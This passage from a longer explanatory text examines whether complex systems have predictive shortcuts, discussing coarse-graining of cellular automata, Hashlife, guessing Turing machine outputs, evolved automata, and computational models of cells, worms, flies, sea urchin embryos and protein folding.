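Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules, in two very different ways. The 240 include rule 110, the only elementary rule proved to be universal.

One way to coarse-grain rule 110 discards as little detail as possible. With blocks of six cells, it could merge only two of the 64 possible states, leaving 63. With blocks of 12, it could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 states. The lost detail doesn't affect later behaviour, so the coarse system is still as complicated as rule 110.

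The other way discards nearly everything. It relies on the fact that rule 110 can never produce the block 01010. Working backwards through the rule's table shows that the pattern 010 can come only from 11100. The block 01010 contains 010 twice, starting two cells apart. The left-hand copy requires the fourth of the seven cells above the block to be 0, but the right-hand copy requires it to be 1. So 01010 can appear only in the starting row. This method divides the row into blocks of five cells and counts 01010 as black and every other block as white. After one coarse step, every block is white and stays white. This is the behaviour of rule 0, which turns every cell white at once.

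This prediction about a universal system is valid at any distance in the future, but it only rules out one particular block. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledged that people might call it trivial, since it is not very surprising that some patterns never appear in the long run. They replied with another example, a 14-state universal automaton that Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik had designed. With a suitable choice for the table entries that the design leaves open, it reduces to a four-state rule in which nothing ever changes. The coarse picture shows three kinds of lasting structure in the original and leaves out the activity around them.

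That reply helps only a little, because the surviving description has some content but covers only the parts that stand still. Israeli and Goldenfeld also pointed out that one can give every cell two components, one following rule 110 and the other rule 128, and then ignore the first. This proves that a universal system can have a nontrivial predictable aspect. However, the two components never affect each other, so the predictable aspect was separate from the start.

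The figure of 240 is also less impressive than it sounds. Of the 256 elementary rules, 226 have some block that they can never produce, so each of them reduces to rule 0 if the blocks are large enough. Another 14 add one or more of the three cells modulo 2, in some cases swapping the colours afterwards, and these have shortcuts like that of rule 90. The trivial description and the known algebra are enough to account for all 240, although many of the rules also have better descriptions.

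The 16 rules for which Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse description are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, with their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. They suspected that they only lacked the computing power to find one. But in each of these rules, changing the cell at one particular end of the three-cell neighbourhood always changes the result. For rule 30 it is the left cell, so we can build a predecessor for any block by choosing the predecessor's last two cells freely and then working leftwards, picking each cell to give the colour we need. Since every block can therefore occur, rule 30 can't reduce to rule 0 at any block size, though some other coarse description could still exist.

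More computing power has not yet produced a coarse description of the 16 resistant rules. Even if the coarse cells have only two states, there are 2^(2^*N*) possible projections for blocks of *N* cells, which is 65,536 for blocks of four and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) avoided trying them all by building each projection one block at a time and abandoning it at the first contradiction. On a laptop, they covered every pair of elementary rules for blocks of up to seven cells and found 56 new reductions, all with blocks of five or six. They left the 16 resistant rules as an open question and had no mathematical method for proving that a rule has no coarse description at any scale.

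Israeli and Goldenfeld nevertheless expected nearly all automata to have coarse descriptions at a large enough scale. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules reduce to another elementary rule, compared with about one in 16 million random four-state rules. They attributed the difference to how little information the large-scale rule contains. Its table grows enormously with block size, but the original eight entries still determine all of it. In an experiment on random rules with various numbers of states, the fraction with at least one impossible block approached 100 per cent as the blocks grew.

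Impossible blocks give only the trivial description, so Israeli and Goldenfeld ran another test in which the projection had to map half the states to black and half to white. The more regular a rule's table was, the more often they succeeded. But they generated these tables with short formulas instead of deriving them from the blocks of real automata, so the test is indirect evidence for their conjecture.

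In *Mastering Uncertainty*, the physicist Didier Sornette (2025) goes much further, citing the coarse-graining work to argue that the message of computational irreducibility is misleading and that irreducibility reflects a failure to find the right variables. The gas law supports this for gases, but the automata experiments don't support it in general. They produced a useful description for some rules, an almost uninformative one for rule 110, and none for rule 30.

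### Hashlife

Unlike coarse-graining, Hashlife saves work without discarding any detail. The American programmer Bill Gosper published this algorithm for the Game of Life in 1984. If the same arrangement of cells occurs many times, the program works out that arrangement's future once and looks it up afterwards.

1. Hashlife divides the grid into squares whose sides are powers of two, and it stores each distinct square only once, however often it occurs.
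2. The contents of a square determine the future of its centre for a while, because outside influences move in by only one cell per step. For example, an 8-by-8 square determines its central 4-by-4 square two steps later.
3. To find that result, the program takes nine overlapping 4-by-4 squares and looks up the centre of each after one step. Together these centres form a 6-by-6 square. Four overlapping 4-by-4 squares within it then give the second step.
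4. The program stores the answer. If the same 8-by-8 square turns up again, anywhere on the grid and at any time, it needs no further calculation.

The same method works for larger squares, and doubling the side doubles the length of the leap. A square 1,024 cells wide determines the state of its centre 256 steps later. A leap of a trillion steps needs a square more than four trillion cells wide, which is manageable if the square is mostly empty or full of repeated parts. A glider gun is ideal because it repeats every 30 steps. Hashlife can run such patterns for trillions of generations and still give the state of every cell.

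In a disordered pattern most of the squares are new, so the program has to compute them. Its store of past results fills the memory, and the extra bookkeeping can make it slower than an ordinary simulation. This fits the hierarchy theorem, which implies that no program can make enormous leaps ahead from every starting pattern in Life or rule 110.

The R pentomino is disordered for many generations before it settles. When Martin Gardner introduced Life in *Scientific American* in 1970, he reported that Conway had followed this pattern for 460 moves without finding out its fate. By generation 1,103 it has settled into eight blocks, four beehives, four blinkers, a boat, a loaf, a ship and six gliders. Hashlife can reuse few earlier results while the pattern is disordered. Once the pattern has settled, Hashlife can skip ahead any number of generations, but a person can then also predict it with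 pencil and paper.

### Guessing the result

Another approach is to ignore how a system works and guess its results from earlier ones. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, tried this on small Turing machines. They ran all 2,985,984 machines with three states and two symbols, using a tape with a right-hand end, where a machine halts by running off that end. They gave each machine the numbers from 0 to 20 as inputs and stopped any run that had not halted after 1,000 steps.

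This gave a sequence of outputs for each machine, often with gaps where a run had not finished. Zenil and colleagues then used a formula finder in the software Mathematica to try to fill the gaps. For example, given 3, 6, 9, 12, a gap, 18 and 21, it would find multiples of three and supply 15. They did the same for the running times and the amount of tape used, and checked the answers by running the machines for longer.

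Zenil and colleagues tested the formula finder on 1,684 machines, after removing those that duplicated another's computation. In the first round, it made wrong predictions for 45 machines and missed values that another 108 produced. They then applied it mainly to the later values in each sequence. After that, it made no wrong predictions and failed to find a formula for only eight machines. Those eight ran longest and produced the largest numbers, much like busy beavers. One of them took 894,481,409 steps on one of its inputs.

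There were too many four-state machines to run them all, so Zenil and colleagues drew a random sample of 56 million. They kept only the machines whose early results matched a function that some smaller machine also computes, which made the test easier. Of 30,955 machines with gaps to fill, the formula finder failed on 69, giving wrong answers for 40 of those. In one case it predicted a running time of 45,925 steps where the machine takes 43,739. That machine's actual running times begin 5, 7, 19, 27, 59, 87, 179, 267. From the fourth term onwards, each is three times the term two places earlier, plus 2 or 6.

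So a person can predict the results of most very small machines that halt without running them, which agrees with the busy beaver census. The eight failures are much weaker evidence of irreducibility, because the formula finder can miss simple patterns. One machine's outputs begin 21, 43, 1367, 2735, 1398111, 2796223, and the finder missed that the second number in each pair is twice the first plus one. Notation can also make a pattern harder to find. Another machine's outputs are 1, 10, 101, 1010 and so on in binary, which is easy to continue, but the finder received them in decimal as 1, 2, 5, 10, 21, 42. It found a formula, but a more complicated one than the binary pattern needs.

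Neural networks can also learn from examples, and the Game of Life has become a test for them. In *It's Hard for Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon tried to train networks to predict Life one to five steps ahead. The networks learned the task reliably only when they had far more adjustable parameters than it strictly requires.

Predicting even a single step of the Game of Life is difficult for standard neural networks. A live cell survives only with two or three live neighbours, so as the number of live neighbours rises from 0 to 8, its next state changes from dead to live and back to dead. The standard units in a network respond more strongly as their input grows, so several must combine to produce a response that rises and then falls. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) covers networks whose units use polynomials,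 which can rise and fall by themselves, but it addresses only single-step prediction.

A network that has learned to predict one step of Life has learned the rule, which we already knew. We would still have to apply the network 1,000 times to reach step 1,000. A shortcut would need a network that predicts a distant step directly, and the number of cells it must take in grows quickly with the number of steps. A cell's state after one step depends on 9 cells, after five steps on 121, and after 1,000 steps on about four million. The work on Life therefore shows how well networks learn a rule from examples, but provides little evidence about whether Life has shortcuts.

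### Rule 110 from three simple rules

Coarse-graining can make a complicated rule look simple. The reverse is also possible, as Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, found by giving neighbouring cells different rules. The cells follow rules 36, 37 and 5 in turn along the row:

- Rule 36 makes a cell black if both its neighbours have the opposite colour to it.
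- Rule 37 does the same, and also makes a cell black if it and both its neighbours are white.
- Rule 5 makes a cell black if both its neighbours are white.

Each of these treats left and right alike. If every cell follows the same one of the three, the pattern ends up frozen or repeating. Noronha grouped the mixed row into blocks of three, with 100 standing for a 0 of rule 110 and 000 standing for a 1. Three steps of the mixture then carry out exactly one step of rule 110. The table follows the middle block of three in all eight cases:

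| Left, centre, right | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 000 | 011 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 110 | 000 | 010 | 110 | 000 | 1 |
| 101 | 100 | 101 | 111 | 000 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 011 | 000 | 011 | 100 | 000 | 1 |
| 010 | 000 | 010 | 110 | 000 | 1 |
| 001 | 100 | 101 | 111 | 000 | 1 |
| 000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The last column is the table of rule 110, so the mixture is universal too. The cases 111 and 011 show how the mixture treats left and right differently, which none of its three rules can do alone. The middle block is the same in both cases until step 2, when the effect of the left-hand block first reaches it. The order 36, 37, 5 is different from its mirror image, whereas two alternating symmetric rules would look the same in both directions.

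The mixture can come to follow rule 110 without the coded start. Noronha also ran it from random rows arranged in a ring. On rings of at least 256 blocks, the whole ring ended up following the rule in about 91 to 100 per cent of runs. At first, different regions followed the rule out of step with each other, and the boundaries between them drifted. Boundaries moving in opposite directions vanished when they met. In some of the remaining runs, all the boundaries drifted to the right and never met. Other runs may have needed more time.

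Random errors create new boundaries. The density of boundaries grows as the square root of the error rate, so to keep a stretch of *L* blocks free of them, the chance of an error per cell per step has to stay below about 0.16/*L*², or about one in six million for 1,000 blocks. The mixture recovers from occasional errors, but a long computation would need very reliable cells. Even a mixture that settles into rule 110 may not compute anything useful, because a universal rule still needs a carefully prepared starting pattern.

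Even if we know how each rule behaves on its own, we may be able to predict almost nothing about the mixture. But if we treat each block of three cells as a single cell with eight possible states, every cell follows the same rule, though a less simple one. Noronha found that describing the three rules takes more information than describing rule 110, so the mixture has moved the complexity into the arrangement of the rules without reducing it.

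Noronha compares the construction with gene duplication, in which copies of a gene can each lose a different part of the original function. Rule 37 makes a cell black in three cases, and rules 36 and 5 each cover two of them, so they resemble damaged copies of rule 37. This is an analogy, since the experiments involved no genes or evolution and Noronha chose the order of the rules.

### Automata shaped by selection

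*Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* (Wolfram, 2025) adds selection to automata of this kind. It treats a rule's table as the genome and the pattern that grows from a single coloured cell as the organism. The program changes one entry of the table at random, runs the new rule, and keeps the change if the pattern's fitness does not fall. In the main experiments, fitness is the number of steps before the pattern dies out, and patterns that never die out score zero.

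Lifetimes rose in jumps separated by long periods without improvement. The Wolfram Institute's version of *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* reports 100 separate sequences of random mutations, none of which seemed to get permanently stuck. One likely reason is that many mutations have no effect. In one three-state example, the pattern used only 18 of the 26 table entries that could vary. The other eight could take any value, so 3⁸ = 6,561 different genomes produced the same organism, and mutations could change one of these genomes into another without affecting the lifetime.

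The patterns are varied and intricate, and the Wolfram Institute's *Foundations of Biological Evolution* describes them as strikingly lifelike. Houghton (2025), in *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution*, also measured fitness by lifetime, but scored whole groups of three-state automata to test whether cooperation can drive the evolution of complex traits.

Later in 2025, Wolfram's *What's Special about Life?* set more specific goals. One was to find a four-colour rule that produces a row of three equal blocks of red, blue and yellow after 50 steps. In one run, selection reached this exactly after about 4,000 mutations. The early patterns in that run looked disordered, but the final one was almost entirely simple. Across many runs, simple targets took fewer mutations than complicated ones. Wolfram also used the outputs of randomly chosen rules as targets.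 Selection usually matched the simple outputs, but it still had many errors on the complicated ones after 10,000 mutations.

Most targets are out of reach for any rule, because there are only about 10³⁸ four-colour rules but about 10⁶¹ possible rows of 101 cells. Even when a rule does produce the target, selection can fail to find it. In a small test with elementary rules, selection reached one attainable target only about a quarter of the time and got stuck otherwise. Whether evolution seems always to succeed therefore depends on the goal and on how many rules there are to explore.

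If we know that selection has perfectly adapted a rule to produce three coloured blocks at step 50, we can predict row 50 without running the rule, but we may know nothing about row 51. When Wolfram selected for equal numbers of all four colours, some of the winning rules had equal numbers only at step 50, and changing one cell usually made the numbers unequal even then. He then also tested each rule on slightly altered patterns, and the rules that passed were robust and mostly looked simple.

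Wolfram argues from these runs that biological evolution works because fitness in nature is a computationally simple goal, and that any system adapted to such a goal will contain recognisable small mechanisms. Neither conclusion follows from the experiments. He chose simple goals, so the runs can't establish that nature's goals are simple, and he admits that there is no general way to characterise biological fitness. He identified the mechanisms by looking at pictures, without a measure that others could apply. He describes the complicated regions as "presumably" irreducible, but nobody has proved that they are.

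Wolfram (2026), in *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful*, calls this approach "ruliobiology". He argues that irreducibility supplies the raw material on which selection acts, and that together they make a great variety of forms inevitable. The runs support a narrower claim, that mutation and selection can produce varied and intricate patterns from short rule tables. Showing that irreducibility is responsible would require comparing these runs with systems known to have shortcuts, to see whether selection produces less variety there. Wolfram says the framework is not meant to model any particular organism, so it gives no predictions that a biologist could check against the shape of a real one.

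## Models of cells and brains built from their known parts

Some biologists model particular organisms by listing the parts, describing how each one behaves and having a computer work out the rest. When such a model gives a wrong answer, it is hard to say why. The list may be incomplete, or the simulation may need too much computing power to run for long enough. Even a perfectly accurate model can leave people unable to explain how the organism works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, isolated this last problem by studying a machine whose parts engineers know completely.

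### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

The machine was the MOS 6507, the processor of an Atari games console from the 1970s. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator that gives the voltage on every wire. The simulated chip can start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and Jonas and Kording treated these three games as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours. They applied standard neuroscience methods to see whether these would lead to the explanation of the chip that electrical engineers already have.

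One such method is to damage part of a brain and observe what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by disabling each transistor in turn. In 1,565 cases all three games still started, and in 1,560 cases none did. Disabling any of the other 385 transistors stopped only one or two of the games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and none is specific to a game like Donkey Kong. A different set of games would probably have produced a different list.

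The other methods also gave results that look meaningful:

| Method | Result on the processor | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the parts into types by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Compare each part's activity with the brightness of the last pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | The five examples have no direct role in setting it |
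| Look for rhythms in the average activity of a region | Each region has its own rhythms, much as in a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's (Granger causality) | Some real influences, but in Pitfall none from the accumulator to the registers | The accumulator does affect the registers |
| Reduce the activity of all the transistors to six signals | Some signals match the chip's clock and its switch between reading and writing | Both matter, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

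The simulator gives the state of every transistor at every moment, so missing data can't explain these failures. Limited computing speed contributed a little, since the simulator was too slow to play the games for long and Jonas and Kording used only the start-up. The main problem was that the methods did not find the explanation that engineering students learn, in which the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers from its registers (small stores) to a unit that does arithmetic, and saves the result. Jonas and Kording could identify this problem only because they already knew how the processor works, and nobody has that knowledge of a brain.

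The study did not test whether there is a shortcut for predicting what the processor will do. A processor can run any program that fits in its memory, so the limits on predicting programs in general apply to it, but they don't prevent anyone from understanding the hardware.

The chip results do not show that brains are beyond explanation. Jonas and Kording describe their use of the methods as naive, and they think the damage experiments would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Brains also have more redundancy and noise than processors, and hundreds of types of neuron, but most of these differences make brains harder to analyse. A neuroscientist who finds a neuron that responds to brightness therefore needs further evidence before concluding that the neuron's function is to signal brightness.

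### The first whole-cell model

*Mycoplasma genitalium* is a bacterium with only 525 genes. Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues (2012), in *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype*, simulated its whole life cycle, from birth to division. They divided the work of the cell into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and making proteins, and chose suitable mathematics for each. The simulation then repeats a simple loop:

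1. Each process reads the current state of the cell from 16 shared variables, which include the number of each kind of molecule and the cell's mass and shape.
2. Each process works out what it would change in the next second, as though the others were standing still.
3. The program combines the changes, updates the variables and moves on by one second, until the cell divides.

The *M. genitalium* model contains more than 1,900 measured quantities from over 900 publications, but many of the measurements come from other species because *M. genitalium* is difficult to grow and study. The code runs to nearly 3,000 pages, according to *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, a 2023 review.

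Karr and colleagues had adjusted the model using the doubling time of real cells, so the fact that the simulated cells doubled in about the same time did not test it. A better test was to delete each gene in turn and predict whether the cell would survive. The model, which left out genes of unknown function, classified 284 genes as essential and 117 as dispensable. Its predictions agreed with laboratory results 79 per cent of the time.

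The model's accuracy at predicting essential genes is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the genes are essential. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*, a review of such models, reports that 382 of 525 genes are essential, so guessing that every gene is essential would be right about 73 per cent of the time. Unlike this guess, the model can sometimes identify nonessential genes, and it shows why each cell dies. Simulated cells without certain metabolic genes, for example, could not make any of their main components, while those without other genes grew normally at first and slowed down as their proteins ran out.

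Karr and colleagues also measured how fast 12 strains with a disabled gene grew, and two-thirds of the model's predictions were consistent with the results. They investigated three of the mismatches. In two strains, a backup enzyme worked too fast in the model because Karr and colleagues had taken its speed from a distantly related species. They looked for a slower speed that would correct the prediction for the damaged strain without spoiling the one for the normal strain, and the speed they found was close to what other researchers had measured in nearer relatives. The third strain survived in the laboratory although the model predicted that it would die. An enzyme called Nox, whose gene resembles the disabled one, could explain this if it did the missing enzyme's job at about 5 per cent of its own top speed.

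All three failures therefore seem to have come from missing data about parts. The evidence for this is good for the two backup enzymes, because independent measurements supported the correction. It is weaker for Nox, because Karr and colleagues inferred its second function from the gene's sequence and position without measuring it.

The model also led to an explanation that nobody had built into it. The time before a simulated cell began copying its DNA varied by 64 per cent, but the length of the whole life cycle varied by only 9 per cent. This is because a cell that starts late has had longer to stockpile the building blocks of DNA, so it copies faster once it begins. The mechanism is still a hypothesis about real cells, but it shows that people can sometimes extract a short explanation from a very long simulation.

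### A cell with as few genes as possible

Another way to reduce the missing data is to remove parts from the cell. In 2016 the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) in California made a bacterium, JCVI-syn3.0, with only 473 genes. It grew, but it did not divide normally. Researchers put genes back until it did, and found that a set of seven restored normal division. JCVI reports that two of the seven were known division genes and that the roles of the other five had been unknown. One of the researchers, Elizabeth Strychalski, said that the ability to write genomes "has rapidly outpaced our ability to predict phenotype from genotype", meaning an organism's traits from its genes. The researchers had the complete genome, so this failure clearly came from not knowing what some of the genes did.

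The improved cell, JCVI-syn3A, has 493 genes. According to JCVI, the number of genes with unknown functions has fallen from 149 in the first version to 92. *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) counts only genes that code for proteins and reports that 87 of these 452 have unknown functions. According to the review *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, 30 genes with unknown functions are necessary for life. The review also describes an effort to assign functions to all 452 protein-coding genes by comparing their sequences and predicting the shapes of their proteins.

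Thornburg and colleagues simulated syn3A using two versions of a model with more than 7,000 reactions. In one, the cell is like a well-stirred liquid in which any molecule can meet any other. In the other, large molecules have positions in three dimensions and must drift towards each other before they can react. In both versions, chance affects when genes become active, so no two simulated cells behave alike.

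In the well-stirred version, 33 of 207 simulated cells starved. Syn3A needs a molecule called PEP both to take in glucose and to recharge the building blocks of DNA and RNA, but it can make PEP only from glucose. If recharging uses more than half of the PEP, the cell takes in less glucose, makes less PEP and eventually runs out. Thornburg and colleagues then added to the model a gene that the designers of the minimal cell had removed, which gives the cell another way to process glucose, and the starving cells recovered. They had not yet tried this in living bacteria.

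The healthy simulated cells doubled their surface area in 97 minutes on average, while real cells take 105 minutes to double. This agreement is only partly a prediction, because Thornburg and colleagues had adjusted the amounts of several enzymes that would otherwise have slowed growth. For example, they raised the number of copies of one enzyme from a measured 227 to 775 to match its concentration in the bacterium *E. coli*. They had reasons to distrust some of their measurements, but such changes make it harder to tell whether the model agrees with real cells because it is correct or because it was adjusted.

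One clear failure of the model was in how it copied DNA. Growing cells had more than three copies of the place where copying starts for each copy of the place where it ends, which suggests that many cells start a second round before finishing the first. In the model this ratio could never exceed two, because the program did not allow rounds to overlap. The cause was a rule that was too simple, not missing measurements, limited computing power or the absence of a shortcut. Thornburg and colleagues could identify the cause because they knew exactly which line of the model set the limit.

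Computing time did limit the three-dimensional version. Simulating 20 minutes took 8 to 10 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), so Thornburg and colleagues ran it for only eight cells and stopped before the cells grew much. In March 2026 the same laboratory published a model that follows syn3A in three dimensions until it divides. Simulating the copying of the chromosome greatly slowed the whole model until the team gave that task its own GPU (Yates, 2026, *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*). On average, the simulated life cycle was within two minutes of the real one. However, the team had repeatedly checked and refined the model against experiments, so this was not a forecast either.

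The Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026) gives the cost as four to six days on two GPUs for each of 50 cells. None of these models runs as fast as the cell itself:

| Model | Time simulated | Computing time | Compared with the real cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M. genitalium*, 2012 | about 10 hours | about a day on one processor core | about 2.4 times as long |
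| Syn3A, well stirred, 2022 | 2 hours | about 4 hours | twice as long |
| Syn3A, three dimensions, 2022 | 20 minutes | 8 to 10 hours | 24 to 30 times as long |
| Syn3A, three dimensions, 2026 | 105 minutes | 4 to 6 days | 55 to 82 times as long |

The figure for *M. genitalium* comes from *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge*. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* instead gives 10 hours on a cluster of 128 cores, but at that rate, running Karr and colleagues' 3,203 simulations one after another would have taken more than three and a half years.

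This table is not good evidence that cells are computationally irreducible, because a cell carries out its reactions all at once, while a computer has to work through most of them in turn, and faster computers would change the numbers. The models also already avoid a great deal of computation. Programs that follow every atom usually advance by about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) at a time, so simulating 105 minutes would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps. The 2026 model averages over the motion of the atoms and still gets the timing of the life cycle about right. For some purposes, then, there is a shortcut that avoids following this cell's every atom, but whether there is another one above the level of molecules is an open question.

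### The worm and its wiring diagram

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986, after tracing them through thousands of electron microscope images. Forty years later, nobody can derive the worm's behaviour from the map. A laptop can easily simulate 302 simple units, so computing power is not the obstacle.

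The map shows which neurons are in contact, but for most contacts it doesn't show how strong the effect is, or whether one neuron excites or inhibits the other. Neurons also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which can affect cells that the releasing neuron doesn't touch. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues measured these effects by activating neurons one at a time with light and recording how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses differed from what models based on the wiring predicted. Experiments on mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides showed that these chemicals account for part of the difference.

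Randi and colleagues also found that their measurements predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring did. Supplying the missing data improved the predictions, so its absence must have been at least part of the problem. Complete data might still not be enough to predict what a worm does over an hour.

Other researchers tune the unknown values. In 2024, Mengdi Zhao and colleagues tuned the connections in a model of 136 worm neurons to reproduce recorded brain activity. When they connected the model to a simulated body, it wriggled towards food in a zigzag much like a real worm's. Because the connections were tuned, the movement does not follow from the wiring diagram alone. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) treats recording neural activity, mapping connections and building models as separate fields, and progress on the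 worm has depended on all three.

### A fly brain with very simple neurons

The fruit fly's central brain is far larger, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A wiring diagram has nevertheless turned out to be surprisingly useful there. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of it in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), in which every neuron follows the same rule:

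- A neuron has a voltage, which leaks away over time.
- When another neuron fires, the voltage goes up or down in proportion to the number of connections between the two. The direction depends on which chemical the first neuron probably releases.
- If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires.

This is much like a local rule, except that a neuron's neighbours are the cells it is wired to. The model leaves out neuropeptides, differences in the shape of neurons, and hunger. Its main adjustable number is the strength of a single connection, which is the same throughout the model.

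Shiu and colleagues switched on the sugar-tasting neurons in their model and let the activity spread. The model correctly identified neurons that respond to sugar and neurons that a fly needs to extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. The team tested such predictions by switching neurons on or off in living flies. They analyzed the circuit that flies use to clean their antennae in the same way. Overall, more than nine in ten of the predictions they checked were correct.

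That is a strong result for such a crude model, and it counts against the view that a wiring diagram is useless without full knowledge of every neuron. But the tests concerned reflexes, in which a signal takes a short route from the senses to the muscles. The model was not built to predict what a hungry fly that has learned something will do over the next ten minutes. Its accuracy also depends on which predictions people test. If most neurons have no part in feeding, for example, a model can easily be right about many of them by predicting that they do nothing.

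Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took a different approach to the fly's visual system in the same year. They connected 64 types of neuron as the wiring diagram shows, then set the neurons' properties by training the network to detect motion. The training used no recordings of brain activity, but the network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Knowing what a circuit is for can therefore replace some of the missing data, at least when the circuit has one clear task.

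Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied when knowing a network's wiring is enough to predict its behavior. They used artificial networks as a control, much as Jonas and Kording used a chip. They gave two networks the same connections but different neuron properties, and trained one to imitate the other. They reported in 2025 that the wiring often did little to determine how the whole network behaved, but that recordings from a small number of neurons could remove most of the uncertainty. They knew the missing neuron properties caused the failure, because they had hidden those values themselves and could see what happened when they revealed some of them.

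Someone who understood every gene in the human genome would still have to look at a particular brain to find out how it is wired. De Domenico (2025), in *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*, calculates that a list of the connections in a human brain would take about 10¹⁶ bits, while the human genome holds about 6 × 10⁹, roughly two million times less. The genome contains instructions for growing a brain, and chance events during growth make each brain different.

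### A sea urchin embryo in on-off rules

One of the most successful models built from known parts describes the early development of the sea urchin. It needs almost no computing power, even though an embryo, unlike a bacterium, has many cells that keep changing and signalling to each other.

Isabelle Peter, Emmanuel Faure and Eric Davidson published the model in 2012. It treats each of about 50 regulatory genes, which switch other genes on and off, as either on or off. A typical rule says that a gene is on if a second gene was on, and a third was off, about three hours earlier. Some rules depend on signals from neighbouring cells, so the model must also include which parts of the embryo touch each other at each stage. Starting from the state of the egg, it calculates which genes are active in four regions of the embryo for each hour up to 30 hours after fertilisation.

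The results matched nearly all the observed patterns. Peter and colleagues also repeated classic experiments in the model, such as blocking a gene or moving cells to another part of the embryo, and got largely the same outcomes as in real embryos.

The agreement comes partly from the model's rules, which summarise decades of experiments in which researchers disabled genes in these embryos to find out which genes control which. Those findings could still have failed to add up to a working embryo if important links had been missing or if the exact amounts of each protein had mattered. Together, the known links were very nearly enough to account for these genes over these 30 hours.

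One still has to step through this model to get its answer, but the steps are so few and simple that a patient person could do them on paper. A sea urchin's cells contain far more molecules than syn3A, but nearly all of that detail turns out not to matter for the question Peter and colleagues asked. This embryo is evidence that development can be predictable even though simulating a bacterium takes a lot of computation.

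### Protein structures without the folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. The forces between the atoms are well understood, so in principle one can find the shape by simulating the folding. In 2011, a group led by David Shaw did this for 12 small proteins on a supercomputer designed for the purpose. The largest had 80 amino acids, while many proteins have several hundred. If each step of a simulation covers two femtoseconds, one millisecond of folding takes 500 billion steps.

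For decades, protein folding looked like a process whose result could be found only by running it. Then in 2020, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 won a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published. For a typical protein, its predicted backbone was off by less than the width of an atom. AlphaFold 2 makes its predictions without simulating folding. It looks up related proteins in other species and relies on the fact that amino acids that touch tend to change together as proteins evolve. A neural network trained on about 170,000 known structures then predicts the protein's shape from these clues, often within minutes.

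By 2026 such predictions are an ordinary laboratory tool. DeepMind's public database has more than 200 million of them, and later programs also predict how proteins bind to each other, to DNA and to drugs. The predictions are less reliable for proteins that switch between several shapes, have no fixed shape, or have few known relatives. In the last case, this is because the program has less data to work with.

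Complexity theory alone would have made people too pessimistic about predicting how proteins fold. In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton studied a simplified protein whose chain lies on a cubic grid, and proved that finding its best fold is NP-hard, so a fast method for every chain would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none. But the proof covers all possible chains, just as the results on rule 110 cover all starting rows. Living things use a tiny selection of these chains, and a protein that could not find its shape quickly would be of little use to a cell.

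AlphaFold is therefore a shortcut in the sense used in the study of automata, but it predicts only the chain's final shape, not the route the chain takes to reach it. Its millions of trained numbers are also not an explanation that a person could learn. Crutchfield and Mitchell's evolved automaton likewise worked before anybody could explain it, and researchers are still trying to explain networks like AlphaFold's.

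### How to tell the causes apart

Missing data and limited computing power are the easier causes of failure to test for. If a model fails because data are missing, adding them should improve it. The new values must come from independent measurements, because a modeller who can adjust 1,900 numbers can fix almost any single mismatch, and such a fix alone proves little. If the problem is computing power, the same model should do better on a larger computer, as the step from simulating 20 minutes of syn3A's life to simulating a full cycle suggests.

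It is much harder to show that no shortcut exists, because the only direct test is to look for one. Ioana Gherman and colleagues found one for a whole-cell model of *E. coli*. They trained a machine-learning program on the model's past runs, and it learned to predict whether a simulated cell with certain genes removed would divide. This reduced the computing time by 95 per cent. The program does not predict other details of the simulation, such as the concentration of a particular molecule halfway through, but whether a cell will divide is often what a biologist wants to know.

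If the search had failed, the result would have been ambiguous, as it is for rule 30, and would have applied only to the simulated cell. An argument that a real cell has no shortcut would first require a model accurate enough that missing parts could not explain its remaining errors, and then a reason to think that no method that needs less computation can reproduce the model's results. Biologists do not yet have a model that accurate for any organism. Even syn3A, which was designed to be as simple as possible, has dozens of genes whose function is unknown.

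## Laboratory experiments on skin, molecules and evolving bacteria

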